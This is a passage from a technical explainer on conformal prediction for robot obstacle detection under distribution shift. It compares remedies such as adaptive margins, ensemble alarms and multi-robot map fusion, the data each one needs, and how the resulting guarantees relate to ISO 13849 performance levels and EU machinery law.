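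The test used the simulated two-lane corridor, where the measured quantity was the average sideways speed of the other two agents. The model trained on five of the ten test environments, and four of the other five lay between two training environments. When the car planned its whole route at the start, generated data without the extra enlargement led to collisions, as fixed calibration had. With the enlargement, the method reached its 90% coverage target in all ten environments, and collisions almost disappeared.

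One of the two methods for calculating the enlargement uses a bound on the root-mean-square difference between artificial and real errors, but the margin formula requires a bound on the largest difference. If 1% of the errors grow by one metre and the rest stay the same, the largest difference is one metre but the root-mean-square difference is only 10 centimetres. The good simulation results therefore do not confirm a guarantee for this method. The other method estimates the largest difference from data collected in the test environment, so that data must be labelled.

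Computing time is another limit, because generating the errors brought each planning step to somewhat less than half a second, while the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second. For obstacle detection, the measured quantity might be brightness. The model would need real detector errors at many brightness levels and could then generate errors for the levels between them, but it could not produce errors caused by something that brightness does not track, such as glass.

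### Changing the margin after each miss

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift* (2021). Their method makes no assumption about the shift and corrects the margin as errors occur. At time t, the robot uses the margin for a working failure rate εₜ. Afterwards, it updates this rate:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the region missed part of an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0085, which enlarges the margin. A success raises it by 0.0015.

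After T rounds, the share of misses satisfies

|(miss₁ + … + miss_T)/T − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (γT).

Summing the updates over T rounds shows that the total of missₜ − ε equals (ε₁ − ε_{T+1})/γ. The working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because a rate below 0 makes the margin infinite, which rules out a miss and raises the rate, while a rate above 1 makes the region empty, which guarantees a miss and lowers the rate. With the values above and ε₁ = 0.15, the bound on the gap between the actual miss rate and ε is 8.6 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, which allows misses in up to 23.6% of them. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.86 points.

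This bound holds for any sequence of conditions, even one chosen to defeat the method, but it limits only the long-run average miss rate. If fog arrives when the working rate is 0.15, the robot could miss 18 times in a row before its margin becomes infinite. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to four but makes the margin vary much more from one round to the next. A method could even satisfy the long-run average by blocking the whole room 85% of the time and ignoring all obstacles the rest of the time. Rahaman and colleagues likewise object that average guarantees like this do not ensure safety at each moment.

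The update also requires the robot to find out whether it missed. That is easy when the robot predicts where a visible pedestrian will be in one second, because it can look again a second later. But the robot finds out that it missed a chair only if it hits the chair, a later view reveals it, or a person checks the recording. If the update counts an unnoticed miss as a success, the working rate rises when it should fall, and the margin shrinks. If the robot noticed none of its misses, the rate would reach 1 after 567 rounds, up from 0.15, and the robot would have no region to avoid.

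### Switching to a cautious controller

A robot could also try to recognise unfamiliar situations and behave differently in them. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, developed such a system, SODA-MPC, for a car that meets a pedestrian. Ten small neural networks predict where the pedestrian will go. Their disagreement is the score, and conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold C so that

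P(disagreement > C | familiar behaviour) ≤ δ,

where δ is the allowed rate of false alarms. Below the threshold, the car plans around the average prediction. Above it, the car avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. At 2 metres per second, that is a circle with a radius of 5 metres after 2.5 seconds.

In simulations based on recorded pedestrians, some were altered to run straight at the car. The alarm went off in 91.3% of unfamiliar cases and 4.4% of familiar ones, and the car avoided all collisions. It got past normally behaving pedestrians in 60% of runs. A car that always trusted the predictions got past them in 70% of runs but hit the running pedestrians. A car that always used the cautious controller was safe but consistently failed to reach its goal. With 20 simulations per method, having no collisions is still compatible with a collision risk of up to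 17%.

The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. The 91.3% was measured on one kind of strange behaviour, and the calibration guarantees nothing about other kinds because it uses only familiar data. The false-alarm rate also applies to one moment at a time. With a larger prediction network and a rate of about 4% per moment, the alarm went off at least once in 13.9% of normal trajectories.

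Disagreement is a less promising signal for missing obstacles. Ten detectors trained on the same images may all miss the same dark chair, and they would then agree. The cautious controller would not help either, because it needs the pedestrian's current position to calculate where they might go. After an alarm about its detector, a robot among furniture would have to stop within space it had confirmed earlier to be clear, or rely on another sensor. Stopping there is safe if the earlier map was correct, but with a 4% false alarm rate per update and one update per second, a robot that stops at every false alarm would stop about once every 25 seconds.

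### Combining the maps of several robots

Robots that share a building can compare their observations. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when robots calibrate on their own laser scans. Successive scans resemble each other and cover only part of the building, so the data are not exchangeable and each robot's label sets may fall short of their target coverage.

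For every location and each of the two labels, "free" and "occupied", a robot computes an e-value, a measure of the evidence against that label. An e-value is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the label is true. Robot j uses

eⱼ = 1/εⱼ if its own label set excludes the label, and 0 otherwise,

where εⱼ is an upper limit on how often its set excludes the true label. A robot that has not scanned the area also reports 0. Each robot averages the e-values of its group, including its own, and rejects a label if the average is at least 1/ε. A quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 1/ε with probability at most ε, so the combined map excludes the true label with probability at most ε.

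The robots divide the failure rate among themselves. With five robots and ε = 0.20, each may fail at a rate of 0.04. A robot that rejects a label reports a value of at least 25, which adds at least 5 to the average. The threshold for rejection is 1/0.20 = 5, so a single robot can reject a label. The method therefore keeps only the labels that every robot in the area accepts, and its guarantee is the same as the union bound. As with the filter that combines several views, one robot's mistake can remove a real obstacle from the map.

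In a simulation with five robots and a target of 80%, the results depended on how many robots could communicate:

| Communication | Coverage | Locations with a single label | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With two neighbours | 99.0% | 43.6% | 97.7% |
| With all the others | 97.6% | 84.8% | 98.2% |

Coverage is high partly because an undecided location keeps both labels and so counts as covered. The accuracy figures are a poor measure of how well the map detects obstacles, because only about 5% of the workspace was occupied. If about 5% of the decided locations were also occupied, an error rate of 1.8% could mean that the map marked more than a third of those occupied locations as free.

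The guarantee also depends on the limits εⱼ, which averaging does not provide. Mahajan and colleagues estimate them from further labelled scans taken under the same conditions as the test, so the restored coverage comes mostly from local recalibration. In the simulation, these scans came from later in the run than the test locations, so a working robot would not have them yet. The labels also come from the robots' own lasers. If the beams pass through a glass door, all five robots will record free space where the door is.

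### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What engineers need | Guarantee that remains | Main weakness for obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local recalibration | Labelled rooms from the deployment site | The full guarantee for similar rooms | Expensive, and lapses when conditions change |
| Margin per condition | Labelled examples of each condition, and the current condition | Coverage within each condition | The robot may not recognise fog |
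| Groups learned from images | Labelled data from similar environments | Coverage within each group | New conditions fall into old groups |
| Weighted examples | Ratio of deployment to calibration probability | Average coverage in deployment | Fails for unsampled conditions and for new errors on the same images |
| Robust margin | Upper limit on the shift | Coverage for every shift within the limit | Infinite margin if the limit on arbitrary changes reaches ε |
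| Generated data | A measurable cause of the shift, and a limit on the generator's error | Coverage if that limit is correct | Misses causes that the robot does not measure |
| Adaptive margin | Feedback on every miss | Long-run average only | Most misses go unnoticed |
| Alarm and cautious controller | Familiar data, and a safe fallback | Limited rate of false alarms | Detectors can agree and all be wrong |
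| Combined maps | Valid failure limits for each robot | Coverage of a single location | Robots with the same sensor share its blind spots |

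## Is the guaranteed level high enough for robots near people?

At best, these remedies restore the level the engineer chose. For the four-legged robot, that level allowed a misdetection in 15% of new rooms. If misdetections occur independently and at exactly this rate, the robot has about a 4% chance (0.85²⁰) of getting through 20 new rooms without one.

The real chance of 20 rooms without a misdetection should be higher, because 15% is an upper limit and not a measured rate. In the simulated rooms, the highest misdetection rate reported for the calibrated margin at this ε was 7%, which would make that chance 23%. Collisions should be rarer than misdetections, because the robot may never drive through the patch of floor that the map wrongly marks as free.

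Rooms in the same building share furniture and lighting, so their failures probably cluster. If all the failures fell in the same 15% of buildings, the other 85% would have none. At worst, every building with 20 rooms would have at least one failure, even though the guarantee for single rooms would still hold.

When a robot stays in one home, its repeated runs are not independent samples, because the guarantee is a probability over rooms, not runs. A margin that is large enough for a living room stays large enough until the furniture or the sensor's errors change, but a margin that is too small may leave the same chair leg off the map every evening. Of 1,000 customers, 150 might have the same misdetection every day while the other 850 never have one.

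### How much data rarer failures require

A manufacturer that chooses a smaller ε needs a larger calibration set. It needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples for a finite margin, and roughly 4.6/ε to be 99% sure that the calibration set it actually draws gives the chosen coverage.

| Allowed failure rate ε | Rooms for a finite margin | Rooms for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
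| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 4.6 million |

If labelling a room took one hour, one person working full time would need about two and a half years to label 4,603 rooms and more than 2,500 years to label 4.6 million.

These are the minimum numbers of rooms. With so few, the margin equals the largest error in the calibration set, so a single overlooked chair could increase it to several metres. Using the second-largest error instead would take about 6,600 rooms at ε = 0.1% and the same confidence. This helps only if the detector rarely overlooks an obstacle. If it does so in one room in 100, a margin for ε = 0.1% has to be large enough for most of those rooms, however many rooms the engineer labels.

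Rooms are easy to simulate, but small differences between simulation and reality matter more when ε is small. A total variation distance of 0.001 between the simulated and real scores raises a 15% limit only to 15.1%, but it doubles a 0.1% limit to 0.2%. An engineer would need thousands of labelled real rooms to rule out a difference that small, and the simulation was supposed to make collecting them unnecessary.

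### Is an average over calibration sets enough?

The 99% confidence costs almost five times as much data as a finite margin, and researchers disagree about whether robots need it. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, defend the cheaper marginal guarantee. They calibrate warning systems, for example one that alerts a driver when a prediction model expects another car to come too close. The guarantee is

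P(warning | the situation turns out to be unsafe) ≥ 1 − ε.

The calibration uses only unsafe examples, so the guarantee does not depend on how common they are. With M unsafe examples, the system can be useful once M exceeds 1/ε − 1. Luo and colleagues also prove that any system that uses only the ranking of the predicted scores must raise a false alarm in at least a fraction 1 − (M+1)ε of safe situations. With nine unsafe examples and ε = 0.05, such a system must raise a false alarm in at least half of safe situations.

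In tests on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the share of unsafe situations without a warning stayed within the theoretical limit, and false alarms were well below 1%. With a 5% limit, a warning system for a robot arm missed 5% of failed grasps and had an 11% false alarm rate. With random numbers in place of the predicted score, missed failures stayed within the limit, but the system raised an alarm in at least 90% of successful grasps.

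Luo and colleagues argue that most drivers will face at most one collision, so they care about the probability of a warning in that one case. They concede that the guarantee is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because several warnings could fail together. As evidence that this does not happen in practice, they report that the miss rate varied little over 100 random splits of another driving dataset, with a variance below 0.003. But at ε = 0.04, the variance was 0.0019, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points and larger than the 4% limit on the miss rate. The splits also mixed the scenes at random and used one trajectory from each, so this test could not measure whether warnings would fail across a whole fleet in shared conditions such as fog.

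Farid, Snyder and colleagues object in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) that a designer usually has only one calibration set. In a small simulated problem with a 5% limit, the average miss rate over many calibration sets met the limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it. The same can happen with the roughly 30 unsafe examples that Luo and colleagues consider sufficient for a 5% limit. The average miss rate is then 3.2% (1/31), but 21% of calibration sets (0.95³⁰) produce a system with a miss rate above 5%.

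Farid and colleagues prefer bounds from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The method trains a probability distribution Q over many predictors, starting from a distribution P chosen without the N training environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those environments,

expected error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. For a drone that had to predict its own crashes, they used 10,000 simulated environments to choose P and another 10,000 to train Q. The bound on wrong predictions was 12.8%, and the rate in new simulated environments was 10.1%.

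An engineer can answer their objection with calibration-conditional coverage, which doesn't require PAC-Bayes theory. Taking a higher rank makes unlucky calibration sets as rare as the engineer likes. Farid and colleagues say that a version of conformal prediction with this property is computationally intractable except in very simple settings, but the split method needs only a binomial calculation to achieve it.

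It also needs less data than Luo and colleagues estimate. They say a high-confidence guarantee takes ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples, which is about 920 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events, and the exact binomial condition requires only 90 examples for the same ε and δ.

For rare failures, the PAC-Bayes bound above is much weaker than the binomial condition. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the PAC-Bayes bound cannot fall below 2.2%, even with no training errors and Q equal to P. The binomial condition supports a limit of 0.05% with the same number of environments. However, the PAC-Bayes bound also covers false alarms and can use the same environments that train the predictor.

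Manufacturers have the strongest reason to want the 99% confidence. A company would probably use the same margin in every robot of a given model, so an unlucky calibration set would affect all of them. But the extra confidence does not stop robots from failing together when they meet the same difficult conditions.

### What machine-safety standards require

Safety engineers usually state requirements as dangerous failures per hour. The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts the safety functions of machines, such as an automatic stop, into five performance levels from a to e. Level d covers an average of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, according to the table from the 2023 edition in Certifico's *EN ISO 13849 Sicurezza Sistemi di Comando* (2025). The upper end is one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous operation.

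Driverless trucks in factories and warehouses must meet this level when they detect people. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that person detection and brake control must both reach level d, and that the truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person. The standard does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the second edition, also leaves out the additional hazards of trucks in public areas. DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026) contains the draft of a further revision.

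The four-legged robot typically took 28 seconds to cross a room at its slower speed, or about 129 crossings an hour. If it entered a new room each time and failures occurred at the full 15%, about 19 runs an hour would include a misdetection. That rate is 19 million times the upper end of level d. To keep it below one such run per million hours at this pace, ε would have to be about 8 × 10⁻⁹, and a finite margin would require about 129 million calibration rooms.

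If a robot entered one new room per eight-hour day, a more realistic pace than one every 28 seconds, a 15% failure rate would still mean about 0.019 failures an hour, some 19,000 times the upper end of level d.

These ratios only illustrate the difference in scale, because the two figures measure different events. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview by the German accident insurers, describes the safety function as a chain from the sensor through the processing to the part that stops the machine. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, engineers calculate how often this chain fails dangerously from its components' failure rates, the share of faults that its self-tests find, and its planned years of service. If the detector misses a chair while every component works normally, the miss does not count as a component failure. The limit ε covers such misses but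 not a broken camera. It also applies per room, whether the robot stays for 28 seconds or a year.

The standard addresses mistakes in design and software through rules for specification, development and testing, not through a failure rate. According to DGUV, the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. An engineer therefore cannot convert a conformal guarantee into a performance level, even if ε is very small.

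Operating experience cannot easily fill this gap. To show with 99% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, a company would need about 4.6 million hours of operation without a failure. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would take almost eight years to accumulate that many. For relays and brakes, engineers can avoid such a test by calculating failure rates from component data, but no comparable data exist for a neural network in an unfamiliar room.

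### What European law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (Northern Ireland Assembly document). According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the AI components that can affect a machine's safety include autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people.

The detailed requirements for such components will come later. A regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moves them from the EU's AI Act into machinery law. It requires the European Commission to add the requirements through further legal acts that must apply by 2 August 2028, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act where they exist, and EUROGIP stresses that the general health and safety requirements apply in full. Whether a coverage guarantee will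 count as evidence of safety depends on what the Commission and the standards bodies write.

The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A detector whose network and margin stay fixed after sale may not fall into this category, but it could if the robot adjusts the margin after each miss.

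### Conformal sets beside other safety devices

A conformal set does not need to reach level d if another device does. Suppose the robot also has a certified laser scanner that stops it whenever something comes too close, whatever the detector and planner do. If the detector misses a chair leg and the planner steers towards it, the scanner stops the robot. The detector's error then causes a delay, and a collision happens only if the scanner fails too.

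Level d limits how often the stopping function fails, not how often the robot needs it, so it allows the detector to err far more often than once in a million hours. The detector's error rate still matters for some designs because it affects how often the robot needs to stop. DGUV notes that one category of safety circuit must test itself at least 100 times as often as the machine needs it, unless the circuit tests itself when needed and still prevents the hazard.

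The scanner can make up for the detector's errors only if it senses the objects the detector misses. Many safety scanners measure in a single horizontal plane near the floor, so they register a table's legs but not its top. Like a depth camera, they can also miss glass. If the detector fails in 15% of rooms and the scanner fails independently in 1%, both fail in 0.15% of rooms. If the scanner instead fails only where the detector does, both fail in 1%. The conformal set is most useful for objects outside the scanner's plane, but no certified device is there to catch its errors. Within the plane, it mainly reduces the number of sudden stops.

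Low speed also protects people, and it does not depend on the robot recognising anything. In one case, the 2020 truck standard allows a truck with more than half a metre of clearance to switch off its detection of people if it drives no faster than 0.3 metres per second. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops from that speed within 5 centimetres. An emergency stop button also helps if someone sees the danger in time and can reach the button.

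A failure predictor can also trigger a stop if it gives enough notice. The drone that Farid and colleagues used took about half a second to stop and received 20 images a second, so the predictor had to recognise a coming crash ten images ahead. In 30 real flights, it predicted all 11 crashes and raised three false alarms. Eleven crashes are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 28%. The team also computed the drone's depth images from the measured positions of the obstacles, so the flights did not test the predictor with a real camera's errors.

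As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a robot whose safety certification relies on a conformal obstacle set. The documented uses on real robots are research trials, such as the 45 runs by Mei and colleagues with the worst-position margin. The studies of runways and railway signals concern industries with strict certification, but they tested detectors on sets of images, not in service. Luo and colleagues list industrial-scale deployment of their warning systems as future work.
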